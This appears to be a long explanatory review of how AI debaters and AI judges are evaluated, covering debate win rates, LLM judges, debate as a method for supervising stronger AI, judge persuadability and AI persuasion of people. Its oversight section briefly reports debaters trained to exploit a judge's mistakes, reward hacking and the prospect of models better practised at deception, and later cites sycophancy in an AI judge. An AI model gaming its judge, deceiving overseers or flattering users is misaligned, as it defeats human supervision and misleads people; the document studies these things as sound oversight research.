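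In an Oxford-style debate, as in Project Debater's public debates, the side that gains more of the audience's votes during the debate wins, so a side can win even if most of the audience still opposes it. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", in which the side in favour won by gaining 20 percentage points while its opponents gained 5.

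Belluzzo and colleagues measured the verdict and changes in raters' opinions separately. Five raters judged each anonymised debate. They named a winner, gave scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions, and reported their own stance on the motion before and after the debate.

### An even contest

The model's 51.2% win rate appears to be a share of verdicts rather than debates, since it is exactly 256 of 500 verdicts and no whole number of wins in 100 debates would produce it. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), which evaluated *Agent4Debate*, instead decided each debate by a majority vote of three experienced judges. The two methods can give opposite results. A model that won 60 debates by three votes to two and lost the other 40 by five to nothing would win 60% of the debates but only 36% of the verdicts.

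If the 500 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 56%. But raters of the same debate probably tend to agree, and if all five always did, the interval would widen to 41% to 61%. The model was roughly level with these debaters, and the data can't show whether it was slightly better or worse.

The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by mean performance score. Its mean came from 100 debates, while each person took part in only about five on average, so some people may have ranked above or below it by chance.

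The study tested a 2024 model that was nearly two years old at publication. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the 51.2% is probably lower than what a current one would achieve.

### Presentation and substance

The model generally scored higher than people on presentational dimensions such as clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as people on most substantive dimensions, including convincingness, evidence and originality.

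A single overall score would obscure this pattern, as InspireScore's total can. Suppose a model leads by 10 points on four presentational dimensions and ties on the other seven. Its mean lead is 40/11, or 3.6 points, which looks like a small advantage in debating even though its arguments are no better. If the designers added a fifth presentational dimension, such as fluency, and the model led by 10 points there too, its mean lead would rise to 4.2 points for the same speeches. The overall score therefore depends partly on how many dimensions the designers devote to presentation.

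The model ranked above three quarters of the people on mean score but won only about half of the verdicts, possibly because points for clarity and formality count towards the mean even if they don't win debates. Another possibility is that a few strong debaters beat the model heavily while many others lost to it narrowly. The raters' scores for convincingness, which measure judged persuasiveness, fit the even verdicts better than the ranking does.

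Annotators can agree on the quality of the arguments in a debate and still disagree about who won. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators assess 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and a model. The annotators scored each argument for its strength and for qualities such as relevance and whether it dealt with counterarguments, then named a winner or a draw. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.86 for the arguments but 0.41 for the winner.

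The side with the higher total for argument strength matched the human verdict 73% of the time. LLM judges' verdicts matched their own totals 55% of the time on average. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because one decisive argument can outweigh several good but minor ones. Still, replacing an LLM judge's verdicts with its argument totals would often change the winner. LLM judges also seldom called a draw. People did so in 24% of the debates and GPT-4o in 2%, while some LLM judges never did.

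### Verdicts and changes of stance

Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' stances tended to move towards the side they had named as winner, whether that side was the model or a person. This doesn't show that the winning arguments changed the raters' minds, because cause could run in either direction.

A rater might name the side arguing for the car ban as the winner because they noticed that its speech had persuaded them. Or they might choose the winner first, perhaps because that side had better evidence or spoke more clearly, and then adjust their stated opinion to match. The rater would give the same two answers in either case. Earlier sympathies could also produce both answers, if someone who already leaned towards the ban judged its side generously and came away more certain.

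To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask all the raters for their stance but only a random half for a verdict, then measure how far each half moved towards the side that a separate panel named the winner. If the raters who gave no verdict moved just as far, choosing a winner couldn't be causing the movement.

As with ratings of speeches, even if raters tend to move towards the side they pick as the winner, the side picked by more raters doesn't necessarily change opinion more overall. If three of five raters picked the side supporting the car ban and moved 2 points towards it, while the other two picked the opposing side and moved 10 points against the ban, the supporting side would win the debate but average support for the ban would fall.

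Raters moved similarly towards human and machine winners, but this result also depends on the raters not knowing which winners were machines. De Wynter and Yuan found that people were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. A debater that identifies itself as a machine might persuade fewer people with the same speeches.

### Expert coaches for the parts, a model for the whole

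Researchers can also ask specialists to evaluate a debate opponent. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) did this in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* with DeepDebater, which competes in American policy debate. In this format, one team proposes a specific plan and the other attacks it, and both rely on cards, which are long quotations from published sources. DeepDebater divides the work among cooperating agents and draws on more than three million cards from school and college tournaments. It is more specialised than Project Debater, which addressed lay audiences.

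Five coaches, each with over ten years of experience, scored "advantages", the sections of a case that explain a benefit of the plan. In each of three runs of the experiment, they compared three advantages by DeepDebater with three by people on the same topic, without knowing the source. On a five-point scale, DeepDebater averaged 4.32 for quality and 4.45 for factuality, against 3.65 and 3.98 for the human texts. The gap was largest for faithfulness, meaning how accurately the short claim above a card summarises it, where DeepDebater averaged 4.81 and the human texts 4.05.

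Specialists can notice faults that a crowd worker would miss, such as a quotation that doesn't support the claim above it. But so few texts provide only modest evidence about the whole system, and the coaches didn't judge any debates. An advantage is part of a prepared case, so a system could write excellent advantages and still fail under questioning.

Roush and colleagues used an LLM, Gemini, to judge whole debates. DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated rounds (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%). The human side was represented by opening speeches that people had written, which are much easier to prepare against than a person who can change tactics. The judge often praised DeepDebater's thorough rebuttals, which a prewritten speech can't match.

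As a check, the researchers gave the same 20 transcripts to Claude and GPT-4.1, which put DeepDebater's win rate at 80% and 83%. A win rate of 83% isn't possible with 20 debates, so some verdicts must have been missing or repeated. The reported kappa of 0.75 between Claude and Gemini isn't possible either. With 16 and 17 wins out of 20, the closest possible values are 0.83, for one disagreement, and 0.48, for three. The judges agreed that DeepDebater usually won, but LLM judges often share biases, so their agreement can't replace a human verdict. Although the paper's title includes the word "superpersuasive", none of these experiments measured attitude change.

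### Grice's maxims as a test for each reply

The Touché competition for argumentation systems scored individual replies instead of whole debates. In its 2025 debating task, systems argued against simulated users for up to five turns, drawing on a collection of about 300,000 arguments (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*). The organisers adapted Grice's four maxims for cooperative conversation into yes-or-no questions. The maxims are quantity (say as much as the exchange needs and no more), quality (say what is true and supported by evidence), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear).

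Entrants could also submit automatic judges. Human experts assessed the replies in 20 debates, and the organisers used F1 to compare the experts' assessments with those of 13 LLM judges. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of replies passed by the LLM judge that the experts also passed. Recall (R) is the share of replies passed by the experts that the LLM judge also passed.

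F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Maxim | Question about the reply | Passed by people | F1 of always answering "yes" | Best F1 of any LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Does it contain an attack or a defence, and at most one of each? | 57% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Quality | Does it follow from the arguments the system retrieved? | 24% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Relation | Does it fit the conversation and oppose the user's stance? | 78% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
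| Manner | Is it clear and precise? | 52% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Averaged over the four maxims, always answering "yes" had an F1 score of 0.67, while the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 0.64. This comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because F1 doesn't count the replies they correctly failed. Precision is a clearer measure of what they contributed. On clarity, people had passed 52% of the replies that Gemini passed, the same share as for all replies. On relation, people had passed 81% of the replies that Gemini passed, slightly more than the 78% they passed overall.

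On quality, people were less likely to have passed a reply if an LLM judge passed it. People passed 24% of all replies, but at most 20% of the replies that any one LLM judge passed. The published figures imply that Gemini passed about two thirds of the replies that people had passed and about nine tenths of those they had failed.

One likely reason is that some judges weren't given the evidence. The judging prompt printed in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, used for six of the 13 judges, has fields for the topic, the user's argument and the reply, but none for the retrieved arguments, so these judges couldn't check whether the reply followed from them. They may have gone by how well the reply read. The organisers' baseline, which copied a retrieved claim word for word, met the quality criterion every time but the relation criterion only 32% of the time. A judge that rewarded fluent replies would tend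 to mark the baseline down and pass systems that had added material of their own.

The competition also defines quality much more narrowly than Grice does. It tests whether statements are faithful to the system's sources, which is useful for a system that is supposed to cite them, but it doesn't test whether they are true. A true statement fails if the system didn't retrieve support for it, and a false claim from the collection passes.

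Some errors have causes other than missing evidence. In one exchange, a simulated user argued that the Earth is round. GPT-4.1 began its reply by questioning whether photographs from space were enough to prove it, then gave further evidence that the Earth is round. The human annotators failed the reply on all four maxims because it had argued the user's side, but all six DS@GT judges passed it on all four. Because the opening sounded like disagreement, a judge had to compare the reply's conclusion with the user's to notice the problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)* (Gohsen, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, 2025) lists such switches of stance among the task's recurring problems, along with systems that gave up and told the user "you are right".

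### Judging replies in context

Suppose the speaker for the car ban argues from exhaust fumes and traffic noise, and the opponent answers only the point about fumes. The noise argument is then a dropped point, which many competition judges treat as conceded. A rater who read only the opponent's speech might still give it high marks. If the first speaker then says "So the case from noise stands", that argument is strong only because the opponent didn't answer the point about noise.

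The Touché questions don't measure how well a system chooses which points to attack or defend. By the fifth turn, a system may attack any of the user's five statements and defend any of its own four earlier replies, but the quantity rule allows only one attack and one defence. A system that always attacked the user's weakest point and ignored the strongest could satisfy all four maxims.

To assess a rebuttal, a judge needs to see the earlier turns and be asked how the reply deals with them. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), an LLM judge reads the debate so far and scores "rebuttal precision" from 1 to 10. To score high, a reply must address a specific argument, locate the error, explain it and show what follows. "Electric cars have no exhaust, so the case from fumes supports a ban only on petrol and diesel cars" meets all four requirements, while "The proposal has serious problems" meets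 none. The score covers only the argument that the reply addresses, so a reply could score well by rebutting one point precisely while ignoring three others.

Measures from other kinds of discussion need care. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, studied models that try to reach a shared position on questions such as city planning. An LLM judge gives each message a reasoning score q from 0 to 1, taking the earlier turns into account, and each participant's stance x runs from −2 to 2. For A participants and T rounds,

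engagement = Σ q × |x_now − x_before| / (A(T − 1))

Engagement is summed over every participant in every round after the first. In these collaborative discussions, process measures, including engagement, matched people's preferences better than LLM judges' overall scores did. In an Oxford-style debate, however, the debaters keep their assigned sides throughout, so every change of stance would be zero, and engagement would be zero too, however closely the two sides answered each other.

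Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, offers a measure that doesn't require anyone to change sides. It uses an embedding model, which turns each argument into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists. For each of the n arguments a in a turn, the method finds the most similar earlier argument b, then averages the results:

similarity = (1/n) × Σ max_b cos(a, b)

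Here cos is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score means the speaker has returned to points already raised. But a restatement of the exhaust argument and a direct rebuttal of it would both resemble the original, so the measure doesn't distinguish repetition from a good answer. Lai therefore recommends it for monitoring many debates rather than labelling single arguments. Even the averages depend on the embedding model. Across 426 debates in six languages, debates in Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian scored lower than English ones with one model and higher with two others. Only Chinese debates scored consistently higher than English ones.

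Recording whose argument a speaker returns to would help. Zhang and colleagues did this in 108 public debates between people by counting the words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side then used at least twice. Winners took up more of their opponents' words than losers did. Annotators checked 50 examples and found that the other side had challenged the point in 26 and supported it in 7. Another 4 were unclear, and in 13 the word didn't mark a shared point, often because the speakers had used it for different ideas.

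These and related counts predicted the winner 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Speech length did not predict the winner. Answering an opponent may help win over an audience, but the causation could again run the other way, since a side with good answers has more reason to address its opponents' points.

Researchers can more easily test whether an LLM judge notices a dropped point if they know where one is. *DebateFlow* (Shippy) proposes generating four-turn debates between models and instructing one side to commit a known fault, such as dropping an argument or leaving a gap in its logic. The judge then scores each side on whether it engaged with the other's arguments, developed its own and adapted to what the opponent did. Planting the fault lets researchers check part of the judge's assessment without human raters, provided someone confirms that the model committed it. People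 would still have to decide how heavily to penalize a dropped point, because leaving a minor aside unanswered matters less than ignoring the argument on which the case depends.

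## Debates with a correct answer: does the judge pick the true side?

Accident records can settle a debate about whether one city's ban on cars in its centre reduced traffic deaths. When a debate has a correct answer like this, researchers can measure a judge's accuracy, the share of debates in which it picks the true side. They can also test whether skilled persuaders lead a judge towards the truth or away from it. Neither is possible when the debate is about whether to ban cars, because nobody can look up which side is right.

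Much of this research aims to help supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them.

### A judge who hasn't read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They gave two copies of GPT-4-Turbo a science-fiction story and a question about it. Over three rounds, one copy defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge saw the question, both answers and the debate, but not the story. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

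The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single adviser who has read the story argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser defends the correct answer half the time, so

accuracy = (A_true + A_false) / 2

where A_true is the judge's accuracy when the adviser defends the correct answer and A_false is its accuracy when the adviser defends the wrong one. A judge who always believed the adviser would score (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as guessing.

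| Condition | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between judging without the story and judging with it. People were also more accurate when they were more confident. After debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those judgements were correct. Letting people question the debaters didn't improve accuracy.

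Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters' skill, for example by generating up to 16 drafts of each speech and keeping the one that another model found most persuasive. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If the first rating is higher by Δ points, then in a debate between two copies of the same model,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

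An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a Δ of about 200. More persuasive debaters had a larger Δ, so judges became more accurate. Accuracy wouldn't have changed if extra skill had raised both ratings equally. In consultancy, where no opponent can reply, choosing more persuasive drafts helped advisers who defended wrong answers more than those who defended correct ones, so accuracy fell.

The debaters' skill may also explain why an earlier study of the same kind of task, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), found no benefit from AI debate. Judges were 84% accurate with human debate and 74% accurate with human consultancy. With AI debate they were 78% accurate, against 80% with AI consultancy, which isn't a significant difference. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations,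 compared with 3% for the human debaters. Khan and colleagues likewise found that when people misjudged a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

The case for debate rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two debaters have read a city's report on its car ban and are debating whether asthma admissions fell over the year, when in fact they did not. The debater assigned "yes" quotes the report's statement that admissions fell by a fifth in June. The opponent quotes the next sentence, which says that admissions rose again in July and ended the year unchanged. The honest debater needs only one passage that contradicts the false answer, so the other debater has to defend that answer against everything in the report.

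This works only if the honest debater finds the passage and the judge understands why it matters. The judge must also be able to check that the passage exists, or the dishonest debater could invent one in reply. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a whole alternative story. They also note that developers had trained the models they used in ways that encourage honesty. A model with more practice at deception might lie better.

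Results are weaker when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on several kinds of task. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), that study found that without hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

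*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a judge decided whether it was right. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge checked the work far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony instead of verifying it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so on these problems most of the benefit came from one competent critique.

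Khan and colleagues improved their debaters by selecting and revising drafts, a milder method than training a model to win. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did train models through debate. In one, accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate led to less reward hacking than a standard method of training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means finding ways to score well without doing the task properly.

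### Judges who already hold an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a subject about which people had strong opinions, whereas readers of an unfamiliar story have no stake in the answer. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, then answered again. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

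| Participants | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. They report that debate helped the mainstream group most, because it beat consultancy by 15.2 points in that group and by 4.7 among sceptics, but this difference arose because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate. The two groups also started only a few points apart, so their general beliefs had little effect on their first answers. This makes the study a weaker test of whether debate overcomes bias than its design suggests.

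In the mainstream group, debate and consultancy each turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 15% of sessions. But consultancy turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

Debate also left people with more realistic confidence, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy, where people consulted a single adviser, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

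The comparison has two flaws. The researchers chose the debate judges, 51 of the original 68 participants, for their thoughtful work in the consultancy sessions, so these judges had more practice and may have been better at the task. The adviser in the consultancy sessions was also wrong about half the time. The published figures imply that people were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, people would have done as well with an adviser who was right 70% of the time as they did with debate, and better with a more reliable one. The consultancy sessions are therefore a fair test of an adviser with an agenda, but they understate how well people would do with one who is usually honest.

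Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' age, politics, education and other traits, along with their answers about COVID-19. When the debaters knew the persona, these judges were 78.5% accurate. GPT-4o without a persona was 69.8% accurate, about the same as people. The personas made the model more accurate than the people it was imitating, which suggests that it imitated them poorly.

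Agreement on individual claims was also low. After debates, the model gave the same answer as the matching person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. The researchers tested these figures against 50%, but given how accurate the model and the people were, chance agreement would be about 61% with a persona and 58% without one. Personas did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

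Rahman and colleagues used only model judges for climate claims, so we can't tell whether the personas resembled real people on these claims. Advisers who argued for the wrong side again lowered accuracy sharply, while accuracy was more stable with debate.

### The Buenos Aires study

Carro and colleagues compared people and models on the same kind of debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. Neither copy had a text that the judge couldn't see. Each of the 507 human participants answered before and after taking part in one version of the experiment.

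In the main debate condition, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had only 92 people and the consultancy group only 80. The debate group also started below chance. If everyone in it had guessed again at random, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, a gain about half as large as the one reported.

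Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, one with other people and one with AI models. Before the discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first of these groups and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 64% for the final figure. Debate seems to have helped people, but by about ten points instead of sixteen.

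Discussion added almost nothing. Combining people's separate answers worked better, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3%.

The model judges below started without any instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
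| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and the fall of Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues point out that the larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training, which left little for a debate to add. Perfil's newspaper report *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si* (4 December 2026) presents the results as evidence for keeping people involved in supervision. However, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were, even after losing six points. The study shows that people gained more from debate than the models did, but it does not show who would judge better when neither knows the answer.

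To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, the researchers instructed each judge model to hold a true or false general belief about each subject. When the judges started from a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the judge both to answer authentically from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if given strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

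Carro and colleagues also suggest that their results could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a judge that alone held a wrong answer. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with 18.7% giving up the right answer and 25.8% a wrong one. This is weak evidence against the premise, because a lone judge faced a majority as well as an argument and had no verified quotations to point to.

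### How far a better advocate sways an AI judge

Opposing advocates in court are seldom equally good, and Suttle and Lillis, of Maynooth University and University College Dublin, measured how much this matters to AI judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 model set-ups decided between the two sides.

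Each advocate model appeared at random on either side. If two advocates won m₁ and m₂ of their n cases against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

A judge that ignored the arguments should have a p near 0, and one that always ruled for the same advocate would have a p of 0.5. Averaged over all pairs, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of cases. The strongest advocate won 63% to 91% of cases against the weakest. The lowest averages overstate the effect of the advocate, because with about 100 cases per pair, one advocate usually wins a few more cases by luck, and even a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04.

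A low p can mean that a judge decides cases independently or that it can't tell good arguments from bad. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest p, but 58% of its decisions changed when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another test, each judge first decided a case without arguments, then saw only an argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano changed its decision 82% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its larger reasoning budget, did so 7% of the time. GPT-5-nano's low p therefore reflects near-random choices between competing arguments, while Gemini seems to decide cases independently.

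With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when the prompt contained only the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the prompt also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

The researchers also tried to separate the legal content of an argument from its presentation by having an advocate model argue against a copy of itself that had received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, but its share of wins ranged only from 51% to 68%. Content therefore had some influence, but this doesn't show that presentation explains the remaining results, since a good advocate may find the lawyers' best points without help.

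### When a judge should be swayed

Scottish Legal News quotes Suttle as saying that a judge should be open to persuasion, because "Otherwise there would be no point in letting the parties argue their case." When the correct answer is known, we can test whether this openness makes a judge more accurate by comparing how often it corrects a mistake after hearing the arguments with how often it abandons a right answer. The total number of changes doesn't show this, and a low total isn't necessarily good, since a judge that never changed its mind would keep all its errors.

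When the correct answer isn't known, researchers can look at what caused a judge's decision to change. A decision that depends on which party comes first is always faulty, but hearings exist partly so that an advocate can change a decision by pointing out a relevant precedent. The change is harder to assess when an advocate makes the same points as a rival, only better. Clearer writing can help a judge understand a sound argument, but if it regularly decides cases, the party who can afford the better advocate has an unfair advantage.

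The judge's task also affects how they should treat missing evidence. Suppose the side defending the car ban forgets its strongest evidence. A judge scoring the debate should count the omission against that side, because the contest is about arguing. A judge deciding whether the ban reduced deaths should use the evidence anyway if they know of it.

Debate as a method of supervision relies on the better argument usually being the true one. Khan and colleagues' main accuracy figures come from debates between copies of the same model, so neither side was more skilled. Arguing for the true answer gives a debater an advantage of about 200 Elo points, which would disappear if the opponent were 200 points stronger. A debater who wins 90% of evenly balanced cases is about 380 points stronger than the opponent. If that debater defended the false answer, the Elo formula predicts that the judge would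 pick the true side only 26% of the time, even with the 200-point advantage for the true answer. These figures come from different tasks, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests why anyone using debate to find the truth should match the debaters' skill.

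## Measuring changed minds: AI against expert human persuaders

Most motions, like the one on banning cars, have no correct answer, and campaigners usually want to change minds rather than win a verdict. Belluzzo and colleagues recorded changes of stance, but they also asked raters to name a winner, which may have influenced the opinions the raters reported. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion before and after a conversation with one persuader, without asking for a verdict. Their four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees.

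### How to compute an effect in percentage points

In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy by answering three questions scored from 0 to 100, and their score was the average. A web application then assigned them at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation, in which ChatGPT-4o chatted with them about a neutral, non-political topic. All the conversations were by text, and the persuasion conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadees answered the three questions again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

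The control group is necessary because people's answers can change even when nobody tries to persuade them. They may think harder the second time, or give a less extreme answer. Since assignment to groups is random, the control group shows roughly how much the other participants' answers would have changed without persuasion.

Suppose the position is that cities should ban private cars from their centres, and the groups' average ratings are as follows.

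| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 42 | 56 |
| Human debater | 40 | 50 |
| Control | 40 | 42 |

The AI group finished 14 points above the control group, but by luck it also started 2 points higher. A regression corrects for this:

effect = (after_T − after_C) − b × (before_T − before_C)

T is the group that heard arguments, C is the control group, and b is how much higher the second rating tends to be for each extra point on the first. If b is 0.9, the AI's effect is 14 − 0.9 × 2 = 12.2 percentage points. The debater's effect is 8, so the AI's is 4.2 points larger.

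An effect of 12.2 points could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it isn't the percentage of people who changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues' regression also adjusts for the issue and for how many conversations the persuadee has already had. It allows for differences between individual persuaders too, because 56 debaters holding 1,030 conversations provide less evidence than 1,030 separate debaters would.

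### AI ahead of every group of people

The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders to compare with the models. One group came from an elimination tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed to change strangers' minds. Another consisted of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The researchers prompted the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by providing information.

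| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the elite debaters has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Among persuadees who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

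Hackenburg and colleagues also report that no individual person did better than the AI. The best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. This is weaker evidence than the group averages because there is little data on each person. The random laypeople held only about eight conversations each, and even the coached debaters held only about 25. The statistical model therefore pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could make an exceptional persuader look ordinary. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were higher than the AI's, but luck alone could easily produce that many.

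These results seem to conflict with Belluzzo and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 and experienced debaters were evenly matched. The models here are newer, but the task is also different. The person being persuaded can object, but no skilled opponent points out what the AI has left out or got wrong. The AI's lead in these conversations therefore doesn't show that it would beat the same champions in a debate.

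### Coaching, length and speed

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

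The paper reports that coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it is measured only against the AI conversations in the debaters' own experiment, while the 4.6 uses the AI's average over three experiments.

Handicapping the AI worked better. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers made a constrained version wait about 92 seconds and aim for an average of 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If p is the share of the conversations collected so far, M the average length in them and E the target, then

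requested length = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if the AI had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the next request would be for (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words.

The constrained AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The constrained AI's effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unconstrained AI's. Length and delay changed together, so it's unclear from this experiment which mattered more, but the difference in length was large. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, compared with 350 for the constrained AI and 280 for the coached debaters, estimated by multiplying average message length by average number of turns. Formal debates usually give both sides equal time, which would remove most of the advantage in word count.

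### Many claims, true or false

An automatic fact-checker extracted the checkable claims from the messages and looked them up on the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 conditions (groups of human persuaders and versions of the AI), the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, predicted the average effect with an R² of 0.89, meaning that a fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in the average effect. For the number of accurate claims, R² was 0.75.

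Suppose one persuader makes 30 claims about the car ban and another makes 20, and 18 of each persuader's claims are true. If persuasion depends on the number of accurate claims, the two should be equally persuasive. If it depends on the total number of claims, the first should be more persuasive, even though its 10 extra claims are false. The results favour the second prediction, but with only 13 averages to fit, one or two unusual conditions could account for much of the difference between 0.89 and 0.75.

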